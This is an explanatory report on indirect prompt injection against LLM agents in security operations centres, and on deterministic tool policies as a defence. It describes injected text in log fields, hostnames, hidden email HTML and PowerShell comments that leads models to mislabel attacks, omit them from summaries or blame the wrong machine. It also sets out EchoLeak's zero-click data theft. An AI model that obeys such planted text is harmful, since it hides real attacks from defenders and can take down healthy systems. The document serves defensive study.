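# Untrusted data inputs and deterministic tool policies for LLM security agents

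## How security agents read attacker-written data and act through tools

A security agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) reads security or operations data and calls software tools to investigate or respond to a problem. Companies use these agents to sort alerts, inspect reported emails, examine computers after a suspected break-in and repair failing systems. Attackers write some of the data that the agents read, and a model may act on text in that data as if it came from its operator. One defence is to put ordinary code between the model and its tools, which enforces fixed rules about which tools the agent can use and what values it can pass to them. These rules can stop an agent from shutting down a server it should not touch. It is less clear how they can help when the agent wrongly concludes that an attack was harmless, or when the rules allow the damaging action.

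### From alert to action

Many of these agents work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's networks for attacks and respond to them. Its SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from servers, laptops, firewalls and applications in one place, makes them searchable and runs detection rules over them. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert, which is a short record of the rule, the machine, the time and some details from the matching log line. Other products raise alerts too. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey by the security training institute SANS, found that 86% of respondents' SOCs respond to alerts from security software on individual machines, 78% to automated SIEM alerts and 77% to reports from users.

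*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) describes analysts who face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real compromises. SOCs are now handing models the first stage of this work, tier-1 triage, in which an analyst either closes an alert or escalates it to a more senior colleague. A closed alert may get no further review, so closing a real one can let the attack continue unseen, but escalating everything overloads the senior analysts.

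Tsegai and colleagues built a test environment using telemetry (the logs, metrics and request traces that running systems record) from a public research dataset of simulated company networks under staged attack. They replayed four days of this data through a SIEM and gave a model one alert at a time. An alert might report that a web server has sent a run of error responses to the same outside address, which is often a sign that someone is guessing file and folder names. A surrounding program puts the alert into the model's context (the text from which the model produces its output), along with the task and a description of the available tools. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its parameters. The call might request a search for all events involving that address in the hour around the alert.

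The model can only request a search. Software parses the request, queries the SIEM and appends the results to the context. The model generates its next output from this longer text, and can request another search or stop. In this environment it has four search operations and a lookup that matches identifiers to machines, and it finishes by choosing to escalate or dismiss, with a written justification. An agent with response powers follows the same loop but has stronger tools, such as ones that cut a machine off the network or disable an account.

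Outside text enters this loop through the alert and every search result. The agent directly affects other systems only at the point where software executes its tool calls.

### Evidence and instructions in one text

The SOC's instructions, the tool descriptions and the log lines all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. David C compares this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. An LLM has no such separation; it predicts the next token from all the text so far.

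In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) finds that LLMs share a fault with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so a whistle could imitate them. A redesigned network, standard from the 1980s, fixed this by carrying control signals on a separate channel. Nobody has built the equivalent for a language model. Developers can mark some text as data, or train a model to give its operator's instructions priority. David C grants that such measures make attacks harder but doubts that they will ever be a complete fix. This argument is about guarantees, so it would still hold for a model that ignores nearly every injected command.

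Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone places text where a model will later read it, written so that the model acts on it as guidance. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, typing hostile text into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues showed that a third party could attack remotely, through a web page, an email or a code repository that somebody else's application retrieved. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on small applications of their own. The results for those models are now dated, but their account of the mechanism still holds, and it already covered both outcomes that matter for a SOC: the planted text could control whether and how an application called other software, and it could make the model summarise a document falsely.

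An attacker who plants a web page has to wait for an application to fetch it, and may first have to improve its search ranking. Security logging removes that wait. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a SOC records an attacker's traffic by design, so delivery takes no extra effort. A web server logs the address a visitor requested and the name their browser reported. A login service logs the attempted username, whether or not that user exists. These are attacker-controlled fields, parts of a record whose content an outsider can choose. One hostile request can carry both the intrusion attempt and a message for the model that later examines it. The attacker in the study has no credentials or internal network access, and knows only that some LLM reads the logs.

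The SOC cannot solve this by discarding suspicious text, because that text is the evidence. According to its documentation, Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* handles several kinds of alerts, including one for a suspicious domain name in a command line inside a container (an isolated package of software). An agent can hardly judge that alert without reading text the attacker may have written.

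Attacker-written text may not reach the agent intact. Real pipelines truncate long fields and convert others to a standard format, which Pandey and Bhujang say could help or hurt an injection. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, studies which fields survive ingestion into a working SIEM and which agents the surviving text can steer, but its abstract gives no results. David C adds that attackers will probably need several attempts to get their wording right, which is a reason to log and investigate failed tool calls.

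### The false verdict and the harmful tool call

A false verdict is a wrong label, summary or finding that an agent gives because of injected text. Pandey and Bhujang report a clear example, in which a log entry recorded an obvious SQL injection attempt, but its web-address field also held text that imitated the end of the log and a completed classification of the entry as harmless. The model, gpt-4o-mini, summarised the entry as routine application traffic. The model had no tools, but an analyst who relied on its summary would have moved on to the next alert.

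A harmful tool call is an action that injected text causes the agent to request and that damages the defender. Suppose an attacker tries to log in with a "username" that reads like a note from the SOC's own staff and names the payroll server as the source of an attack. An agent that can isolate machines then requests that the payroll server be taken offline. If the software executes the request, one failed login has taken down a healthy system. David C advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent has.

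A tool call has to pass through software that can refuse it, but a false verdict can do harm just by misleading whoever reads it. A verdict can also lead to a tool call, since closing an alert is often one. Google Cloud describes customers' workflows in which its triage agent's verdicts help automate alert closure and remediation. An agent whose job is to clear false alarms needs permission to close alerts, so the rules will allow the call, and whether it does harm depends on whether the verdict is correct.

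Injected false verdicts would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes in a SOC that runs a common agent design, because these designs already wrongly dismiss many alerts. Tsegai and colleagues tested five such designs on the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 against recorded conventional attacks, mostly scanning and folder-guessing. Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. The agents were especially prone to dismiss an attack when their searches returned nothing, although an empty result shows only that one search found nothing. A new design, in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision and another judges the dispute, cut the missed share to 3.1% on the same model.

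### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

A tool policy is a set of rules, checked by code outside the model, on which tools an agent may call and with which parameter values. If a triage agent can search logs and close alerts but has no tool for isolating machines, it cannot isolate the payroll server even if it follows the note. An agent that does need to isolate machines might have permission to do so only for office laptops, in which case the software refuses a call that names the payroll server. The check is deterministic, meaning that the same call, rules and recorded state always produce the same decision, with no model judgement involved.

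*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype with about the simplest policy possible. A Mistral model reads alerts and recommends closing or escalating them, while a layer of code permits only read actions and logs every decision. The trial covered six synthetic alerts, too few to measure the agent's accuracy well. The design is instructive, though, because an agent that can't change anything can still recommend closing an alert about a real attack.

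A developer could write the same restriction into the prompt by telling the model never to isolate a server. But that sentence would share a context with the attacker's text, and the model's output would depend on both. Pandey and Bhujang tried a similar prompt rule, telling gpt-4o-mini that field values were untrusted data and not instructions. Injections succeeded less often, but some still worked. A rule in code does not depend on the injected text. The software compares "payroll server" with a list of laptops and refuses, whatever the username contains.

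Microsoft's *Keep policy evaluation deterministic and out of LLM control loops* (2026), a design decision for a toolkit that checks agents' actions before execution, bars any LLM from deciding whether to allow or deny an action. It reasons that fixed rules give reproducible results that engineers can test and audit, and that they run in under a millisecond, while a guard built on an LLM adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The drawback, according to the same document, is that any nuanced reading of open text has to happen elsewhere, for instance while people draft the rules. Code can check that a machine is on the list of laptops, but it can't determine whether the evidence justifies isolating that laptop.

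The principles behind tool policies appear in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight for designing mechanisms that control access to stored information. Under least privilege, every program runs with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, even during recovery and maintenance. For a security agent, this requires an enforcement point, a place in the software that every tool call must pass through to be allowed or refused. If the agent can also reach the SIEM through a forgotten script, the rules aren't enforced on that route.

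Their opening section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, also argues for what engineers now call default deny, which refuses every call that no rule explicitly permits. The rules will eventually contain a mistake. Under default deny, a forgotten permission blocks legitimate work and people complain within the day, whereas in a system that allows calls by default, a forgotten prohibition lets a bad call through, possibly without anyone noticing.

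Complete mediation is the part of this scheme that fits agents badly because, as Saltzer and Schroeder describe it, it depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. At the enforcement point, every call comes from the security agent, whether an analyst's question or a line in a log prompted it. David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that an outsider can persuade to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This rule is attractive for an email assistant, but a security agent reads strangers' text nearly all the time, so applying the rule literally would leave it unable even to search logs.

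Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, particularly ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can produce false confidence in the system as a whole. Their warning applies to a well-made tool policy, which is close to being such a mechanism.

### What agents may do without approval in 2026

Security teams have widely adopted AI but have mostly kept a person in control of consequential actions. The available surveys use different definitions, and some come from companies with products to sell, so their figures indicate only a rough order of magnitude. Crowley's survey of 444 respondents found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools and 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow. In *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Darktrace, 67% said their organisation uses agentic AI. On autonomy, 14% let AI take some remediation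 actions independently, 70% let it act with human approval and 13% accept only recommendations. Chief information security officers reported independent action more often (18%) than threat analysts (9%), who are closer to the work.

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a lower figure for full autonomy, with 7% of organisations that use AI for security saying it operates with very little oversight. Automated incident response was still among the common uses, at 39%, and 37% of practitioners were confident in AI's alert triage without human review. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had pointed them in the wrong direction at least once in the past year.

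Human approval is a weaker safeguard than readers might infer from the 70% figure. The person who approves an isolation often decides based on the agent's account of the evidence, which injected text may have shaped. According to Crowley, the greatest AI risk in the SOC comes from the analyst who trusts a bad tool, more than from the tool itself.

The large vendors' products show a similar division of authority. Google told SiliconANGLE (2026) that its Triage and Investigation agent had processed more than 5 million alerts in a year. Its containment and response agents are still in preview, and TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* describes fixed playbooks that keep their high-impact actions under an analyst's control. An administrator sets the identity and permissions of each Microsoft security agent, which is a common form of least privilege.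 Dismissals get less supervision. Microsoft says its Phishing Triage Agent resolves on its own the user reports it classifies as false alarms, and people see only the ones it classifies as malicious.

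## Log fields and hostnames that mislead an AI analyst

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, May 2026) measures how often injected text leads a model to a false verdict. The model only reads log entries and writes about them, so even the strictest tool policy would not have stopped any of the successful attacks.

### The experiment

The attacker in the study is an outsider who cannot alter a log entry once the SIEM has stored it. The attacker's goal depends on the model's job. When the model labels entries, the attacker wants a malicious entry labeled benign. When it writes incident summaries, the attacker wants a summary that omits the attack or plays it down. If the model also recommends a response, the attacker's best result is advice to do nothing.

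Pandey and Bhujang used a program to generate their log entries, borrowing field names and attack scenarios from two public research datasets. The attacks included SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords, and data smuggled out inside domain-name lookups. Each test used 200 entries, 120 of them malicious. The program appended the injected text to one randomly chosen attacker-controlled field in each malicious entry and left the harmless entries unchanged. gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, then processed the entries at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly repeatable.

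The injected text came in four kinds. A direct override is an order to ignore earlier instructions and call the entry benign. A false claim of authority (a "persona hijack" in the paper) reads like a note from a SOC administrator who has already approved the entry. Forged structure imitates the markers around the log, so that the log seems to end and be followed by a finished verdict. The fourth kind is an override disguised as encoded data, which might confuse a keyword filter.

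Pandey and Bhujang tried each kind against four set-ups, all of them simple enough for a developer to add without touching the SIEM or retraining the model:

- naive: the prompt runs the field names and values together, after a bare statement of the model's role
- structured: tags surround each field, and the prompt states that field values are untrusted data
- sanitised: the structured prompt, plus a filter that replaces likely injection phrases before the model sees them
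- constrained: the structured prompt, plus code that reduces the model's answer to one of a few fixed labels or sentences

Four kinds of text, four set-ups and three tasks make 48 combinations. The success rate for each is the share of the 120 malicious entries on which the attacker got the desired kind of answer.

### Which injected text worked

In the labelling task, neither direct overrides nor fake encoding got a malicious entry labelled benign under any defence. Overrides succeeded at most 15% of the time in summaries and 9% in advice, while fake encoding never worked in either. The other two kinds were much more effective. The table gives their success rates in per cent, from Pandey and Bhujang.

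| Task | Injected text | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label | Forged structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary | False authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Advice | False authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Advice | Forged structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Each figure is based on 120 entries, so the margin of error is roughly 7 to 9 percentage points. The fall from 96% to 27% is well outside that margin, but smaller differences, such as 17% versus 22%, may be chance.

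All 48 combinations contain injected text, so the study doesn't directly measure how often the model would miss these attacks without it. The failed overrides provide a fairly good substitute for that measurement. In the labelling task, the model labelled none of the 120 malicious entries benign when they carried an override, so the attacks themselves were not hard to spot. When a false claim of authority replaced the override, the model labelled 82 of them benign. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that the model noticed the signs of attack but gave them less weight once someone with apparent authority had vouched for the entry.

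Pandey and Bhujang suspect that overrides fail because developers have trained models against that well-known phrasing. Earlier research had found overrides effective, and the study shows how quickly such findings go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program with no LLM in it, and calibrated it to published results. It predicted that overrides would get 92% of malicious entries past the naive labeller, but the figure for gpt-4o-mini was zero. Their own numbers may also go out of date, since they tested one small model that was already old when the paper came out. A SOC that buys a newer model can't assume that the 68% figure still holds or that the problem has gone.

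Averaged over every kind of text and every task, the success rate fell from 26.6% with the naive prompt to 17.3% with the structured prompt, 13.2% with the phrase filter and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages make the defences look better than they are, because half of the combinations involve text that almost never worked, which an attacker can avoid using. For false authority and forged structure alone, the averages are 50.5%, 33.2%, 22.5% and 23.5%, in the same order, and constraining the output no longer has any advantage over filtering phrases. An attacker who knew which of these two texts suited the task would do better still, since the more effective one succeeded at least 17% of the time for every combination of task and defence.

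The defences' false-alarm rate is unknown. Pandey and Bhujang included 80 harmless entries in each test to expose any defence that labels everything malicious, but their tables report results only for the malicious entries.

### Why summaries are the weakest task

A model makes one decision when it labels a log entry, but to summarise the entry it must decide which evidence is important, what to leave out and how to express doubt. Injected text can influence each of these decisions. Forged structure appears to affect which evidence the model considers important. When a fake verdict follows a marker that seems to close the log, the model treats the verdict as an established finding and writes its summary around it.

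Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An attack on the labelling task succeeds only if the model outputs "benign", whereas an attack on the summary task succeeds if the summary follows the injected instruction, omits the attack or ends in a benign judgement that the log contradicts. Summaries can fail in more ways, so one would expect more failures. The looser standard is still reasonable for a SOC, since an analyst who reads a summary that omits the attack will move on just as surely as one who reads "benign".

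With forged structure and the naive prompt, 96% of summaries misled the reader, but the study counted none of them as containing an explicit benign label. Pandey and Bhujang infer that a monitor looking only for such labels would miss nearly all of these attacks. Yet the summary in their own example states that the entry "has been classified as benign", so the study must have used a narrower rule than a plain word search. A word search might therefore catch more attacks than they suggest, though it would still miss a summary that never mentions the attack.

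### What constrained output can and cannot guarantee

Constraining the output resembles a tool policy in that ordinary code limits the values the model can pass on. Under this defence, the model could not write a paragraph of reassuring prose and could give advice only by choosing one of three pre-written sentences. The defence did help with summaries, where forged structure succeeded about half as often as with the structured prompt alone (38% against 75%).

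But the code acts only after the model has read the log. If the forged verdict has changed how the model reads the entry, the model picks the template that leans towards benign. The code accepts this answer because it checks only that the template is permitted, not whether the answer is true. A SOC cannot remove "benign" from the list of templates, because most alerts really are false alarms.

In the labelling task, false claims of authority succeeded 15% of the time with the structured prompt and 33% when the developer also constrained the output, a difference well outside the margin of error. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice makes the model's deference to the supposed administrator more likely to change the result. They describe the choice as binary, though elsewhere they list three labels (benign, suspicious and malicious). Alternatively, some hedged answers that would not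 have counted as benign in free text may have become "benign" when the code had to reduce them to one word. Nobody has tested either explanation. Developers should therefore measure the effect of restricting the output instead of assuming that it can only help.

Besides restricting format, Pandey and Bhujang want the model to cite the specific fields that support a benign judgement, and to recommend inaction only when the evidence is explicit and machine-checkable. These requirements would defeat the cruder claims of authority. If a username field contains a note that an address is on an approved list, software can check the list itself, which the SOC keeps where the attacker cannot edit it. They would help less with alerts that require interpretation, such as whether an unusual login at night was an employee working late.

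### What an outsider can write in a log

Injected text needs a field long enough to hold it. The user agent, a label that a browser or other program uses to identify itself to a web server, has the most room, and whoever sends the request can put anything in it. Requests that never reach their target are also logged. SC Media reported on an August 2026 demonstration in which a firewall blocked a request, but the injected text in its user agent still reached an AI agent that could make changes. URLs offer similar freedom, and an attacker can type one into a browser's address bar.

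LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes tests of several such fields by a consultant at SpiderLabs, the security company's research team. He built a small chatbot to help SOC analysts and gave it log extracts dated August 2025. He put injected text in the user agent of a web request, in the URL of a web request, and in the username of a failed SSH login. The injected text was an instruction to replace the attacker's address with a different one in the summary and not mention the change. In all three cases the summary showed the false address. The tests show that these fields can carry an attack, but the post gives only individual responses, with no success rate. It doesn't name the three models used across the series, and the tests did not involve a commercial product.

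The third test used Windows, which records each failed login as an event that many SIEMs collect. Windows documentation gave a limit of 20 characters for usernames, which would have left little room for injected text, but the consultant tried longer ones. Windows recorded all 120 characters he put in the username and all 120 he put in the domain field beside it. He stopped there without finding the actual limit. Text split across the two fields led the model to report that the failed login came from a workstation called PAYROLL and to recommend that analysts investigate the false address.

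SpiderLabs withheld this case until it had contacted Microsoft. Microsoft's security response team decided the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing, according to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*. SpiderLabs had asked about the length of the username and domain fields, so the reply isn't a judgement about prompt injection in any Microsoft AI product.

The model correctly reported a failed login but attributed it to the wrong machine, so a check on the verdict would have found nothing wrong. An analyst might spend an hour on the payroll workstation while the attack continued elsewhere. Seymour lists such decoy investigations among the results an attacker can get through log fields, along with suppressed detections, tool calls that the attacker directs and "denial of analysis", where the agent cannot reach any conclusion. A decoy could also trigger an action that the policy permits,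 such as isolating PAYROLL if the agent is allowed to isolate workstations.

Ordinary code can easily catch some of these errors. The original event still contains the true workstation name and address in separate fields, so a program can compare them with the summary. The program cannot check in the same way whether the request was an attack, which is the conclusion the SOC wanted from the model, because no field in the event records that.

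### How much text a hostname can hold

Outsiders can get a hostname, the name of a computer on a network, into a defender's logs in several ways. A company that runs its own public server for DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, may log any name that strangers look up. Some servers look up the name registered for a visitor's address, and whoever controls that address chooses the name. In the type of Windows login that SpiderLabs tested, the connecting machine reports its own workstation name.

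RFC 1035, the 1987 standard for DNS, limits each label (the part between two dots) to 63 bytes and the whole name to 255. Some of those bytes record label lengths, leaving at most 253 visible characters, including the dots. Conventional hostnames use only letters, digits and hyphens. Windows computers have a DNS hostname of up to 63 characters and an older NetBIOS name of up to 15, which many logs still show. The comparison below assumes that an English word and its separator take about six characters.

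| Field | Limit | Room for text |
|---|---|---|
| User agent | None in the HTTP standard; web servers usually stop at several kilobytes | A thousand words or so |
| Windows username and domain, failed login | At least 240 characters together | About 40 words |
| Full DNS name | 253 characters | About 40 words |
| Windows DNS hostname | 63 characters | About 10 words |
| Windows NetBIOS name | 15 characters | 2 or 3 words |

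The text that SpiderLabs placed in the two Windows fields is 186 characters long, short enough for a full DNS name even with a dozen more characters for the attacker's own domain. The model followed the text even though it contained no spaces, so the ban on spaces in hostnames is not much of an obstacle. A NetBIOS name is too short for even the shortest false claim of authority that Pandey and Bhujang print as an illustration, which has 24 characters.

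Hostname character rules should hinder forged structure more than plain wording, because forged structure relies on brackets, slashes and line breaks that a proper hostname cannot contain. However, DNS is less strict than the naming convention and can carry almost any byte in a label. What the model reads depends on how the logging software writes unusual characters. A field's official limit may also differ from what a log accepts, as the Windows usernames showed, but SpiderLabs did not test the workstation-name field in the same way.

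There is little direct evidence that hostnames can carry injections. None of the SpiderLabs tests put the injected text in a hostname, and PAYROLL was a name that the model wrongly reported after reading a username. Pandey and Bhujang's program chose at random from fields that included DNS names, so some of their successful injections may have used one, but they report results by kind of text, not by field. A full DNS name can probably carry an effective injection, since the model receives it as text like any other value, but a published test would be stronger evidence than this inference.

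An attacker may be able to get a long message through short fields by splitting it across log entries. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested text split so that each entry looked harmless to a filter that examined entries one at a time. The model had all the entries in its context, and the attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. A SOC's filter therefore has to examine the same set of entries as the model.

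### Attacks on working products

The weakness in SpiderLabs' test chatbot has also been found in a product, Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps Google Cloud customers understand their systems, partly by summarising logs. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), from the security company Tenable, reports that an attacker could put text in a request's user agent and wait for a customer to ask about recent activity. The assistant then read the log entry, and its answer could include a link to a phishing page. The customer had to open an additional panel to see the full entry with the injected text. Tenable also warned that an attacker might be able to misuse other services connected to Gemini, and rated the risk as medium.

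Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and the following March Google announced a fix that would stop the assistant's log summaries from displaying clickable links. This deterministic output control is sensible because it removes the easiest route from a manipulated summary to a stolen password. However, the model still reads the same log data and can still describe it incorrectly.

Attackers who have already broken into a machine can write in more places. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, describes a demonstration in which the security company Sygnia put comments in a script written in PowerShell, the Windows scripting language. The script downloaded Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords. PowerShell ignores comments when it runs a script, but the logs can preserve them, and Sygnia used them to tell the AI to leave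 the obvious signs of Mimikatz out of its summary. Sygnia reported that it successfully manipulated the summaries that SOC analysts see.

The wording differed from the kinds in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. It described the task as an authorised exercise and added that the analyst would see the raw log next to the summary, which could make a misleading summary seem harmless. The product may have displayed both, but the raw log would protect only analysts who read it, and the summary is meant to save them from having to.

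### Other models and larger batches of logs

Pandey and Bhujang's results come from one model and invented logs, so they need checking against other tests. In July 2026, Karanjai and colleagues published a test of three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained injected text. The attacks tried to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take control of the output. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at worst. Combining input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks cut the success rate by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still worked.

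The starting figure is far above the 26.6% in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, but the two averages cover different attacks and goals, so they aren't directly comparable. More usefully, both studies found that layered defences helped a great deal but still let some attacks through. At 8.4%, an attacker who can keep sending requests would expect about one success in twelve attempts. Each attempt also leaves the defender a record of the injected text.

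The number of log entries the model reads at once may matter as much as its defences. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 2,250 runs on five small open models, all from 2024 or earlier. The system stored log excerpts in a database, retrieved those that best matched the analyst's question and gave them to the model to summarise. The attacker injected text into a user agent field so that the summary would include an instruction to contact the attacker's email address. This worked in 362 runs, or 16.1%.

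About 90% of those successes came from batches of ten log entries. With one poisoned entry among ten, the attack worked 60.4% of the time, succeeding in every run against Qwen 2.5 7B and in 90% of runs against Mistral 7B. With one poisoned entry among 50, it never worked, even though the system retrieved that entry every time. In small batches, repeating the poisoned entry cut the success rate to 13.6%, perhaps because the models treated the repeated text as noise.

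Some of the zeros came from tests with one poisoned entry among 100, which the system never retrieved, so they don't measure the models' resistance. The Emerging Evaluations Project is also cautious about Phi-3 Mini, the least susceptible model at 2.4% across all conditions. A model may resist an injection because it is bad at following any instructions, including the analyst's.

Large batches are not reliable protection, because investigations usually narrow the evidence to a few entries, and the attackers' own are likely to be among them. Small organisations may have few entries to begin with.

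Some developers therefore run text through an injection detector, a classifier that tries to recognise prompt injection, before it reaches the model. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested one on text written for SOC systems. NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for placing checks around a language model, caught only 25.0% of the injections in its default configuration. A version adapted to log content caught 94.5% and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless text. The test texts came from the project's own collection, and attackers who adjust their wording to the detector may get more injections past it.

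Even a 0.1% false positive rate is high here, since it would produce a thousand false flags in a million log entries. Deleting the suspicious field from a flagged entry would lose evidence, so the SOC must also decide how else to handle the entry. An ordinary browser would not normally identify itself as a SOC administrator, so a true detection is itself good evidence of an attack. It makes sense to send such an entry to a person, whatever verdict the model would have given.

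## Emails, attachments and malware samples written for AI inspectors

An email or program file can hold pages of text, nearly all of it chosen by the attacker, whereas text injected into a log has to fit into a field. Most of the successful log injections came from researchers' tests, but security companies have found text aimed at AI inspectors in real phishing emails and malware. None of these companies has reported that the text fooled the inspector it was written for. That is only mildly reassuring, because companies can report only the emails and files that somebody caught.

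### What a model reads in an email

Most emails are written in HTML, which contains the text and instructions for its size, colour and position. A sender can hide words from the recipient by setting their size to zero or making them nearly the same colour as the background. The recipient then sees an ordinary message, perhaps with an odd gap.

An AI inspector often processes an email's HTML, or text extracted from it, so its input includes hidden words as well as visible ones. If the extraction discards the styling, the model cannot distinguish the hidden words from those the recipient would have seen.

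Software could remove the hidden text by rendering the message as a mail program would and giving the model only the visible text. This would also remove good evidence, since few honest senders hide paragraphs of unrelated prose. Blocking every email with hidden text isn't practical, because many newsletters hide a line of preview text for the inbox list. Labeling the hidden text as invisible to the recipient and passing it to the model would be more useful. An attacker could still put the same words in visible text at the bottom of a long message, where few people would read them.

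### Phishing emails padded with harmless text

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott described two such emails that had reached customers of their employer, Sublime Security, which sells AI-based email filtering. One was a fake warning about a cloud storage account. Its HTML contained, in zero-size type, the terms of a real Adidas offer copied from a newsletter in an online archive of marketing emails. The other email imitated a health insurance announcement and hid a passage from a romance novel by setting it in almost the same colour as the background.

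Neither passage contains an instruction. The attackers apparently wanted the whole message to resemble a newsletter or a subscription story, the kind of email that filters let through. Spammers padded emails with innocent words to fool statistical filters long before LLMs existed. Bertiger and Wescott class the new version as indirect prompt injection, but that stretches the term, which usually means text that a model treats as instructions. The difference matters for defence because an injection detector that looks for commands would find none in the terms of a shoe sale.

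Sublime's system flagged both emails as malicious. For the storage email, the evidence included brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a first-time sender. For the insurance email, Sublime's AI analyst also flagged the irrelevant story. "We did not see it work," Wescott told IT Brew, though he could imagine a case where it would. He first noticed the tactic about three months before the interview and saw a few dozen distinct examples that week. Bertiger and Wescott think enough padding could change a verdict when the other signs of phishing are weak. These observations come from one vendor and concern its own product, so they don't show how other filters would perform.

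Explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions attract headlines but make up less than 1% of what Bertiger and Wescott see. A month later, their colleagues Scholten and Filar found an attack closer to that kind. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a campaign to steal passwords through fake document-sharing emails, some sent from business accounts the attackers had taken over. The example it prints has a block of small grey text below the lure and a long blank space. The text looks like data about the tabs open in a user's browser, and part of it is in the first person, as if an AI were explaining how it uses that data. Scholten and Filar believe the attackers wanted a scanner to treat the text as its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. Sublime's AI analyst flagged these emails too.

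The attacker may instead have drafted the email with a browser's AI assistant and accidentally pasted in some of the assistant's background text. The block opens with a remark about very old HTML editors, which sounds like part of a request for help with writing the email. Scholten and Filar do not discuss this possibility, but they allow that the fake browser data could have other uses, such as a marker for tracking a phishing kit. The campaign was real, but it is less certain that anyone designed this text to fool a scanner.

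### EchoLeak: data theft through an assistant's answer

Besides changing a verdict, text injected into an email can make an agent with mailbox access forward messages, delete them or send out data, according to Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. The best-documented case of data theft is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot is an office assistant, not a security agent, but it reads both strangers' emails and confidential documents, as a security agent might.

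Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, reported it to Microsoft, and published its account in June, after the fix, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the user's emails and files for material relevant to a question and adds it to the model's context. That material can include an attacker's email. In the general form of the attack, the injected text makes the model put private information from the context into a web address in its answer. When the user's browser requests the address, the attacker's server receives the information.

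In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) recognised this as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. The usual version sends data out when the user clicks a link, but EchoLeak needed no click. Browsers load images automatically, so an answer that contains an image address can send data out as soon as it appears. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that a single crafted email from an outsider with no account was enough for the attack.

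Microsoft already had defences against this. Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack got past both a classifier meant to recognise injected prompts and a feature that removed links. The classifier's failure is less surprising, since it has to classify text by its meaning. Ordinary code can remove links, but it has to recognise every way of writing one. A tool policy has the same weakness if its code interprets a parameter differently from the program that carries out the call.

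Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, Information Security Buzz reported. The company's advisory described the flaw as AI command injection and rated it critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The only known successful EchoLeak attacks were by the researchers who found the flaw.

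A policy that checked only tool calls could easily have missed EchoLeak. Copilot searched material its user was entitled to see and wrote an answer, as it is meant to do. The data leaked when that answer was displayed. To stop this, the rules have to treat the answer as an output channel too, for instance by letting it load images only from allowlisted addresses.

Willison attributes attacks of this type to combining access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A security agent that examines reported emails can easily have all three, because it may search internal logs for related activity and open links to see where they lead. The software could enforce a strict rule that the agent opens only addresses that appear, character for character, in the reported email. This would prevent the model from sending out stolen data in a new address, although it could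 still reveal a little through its choice of which links to open.

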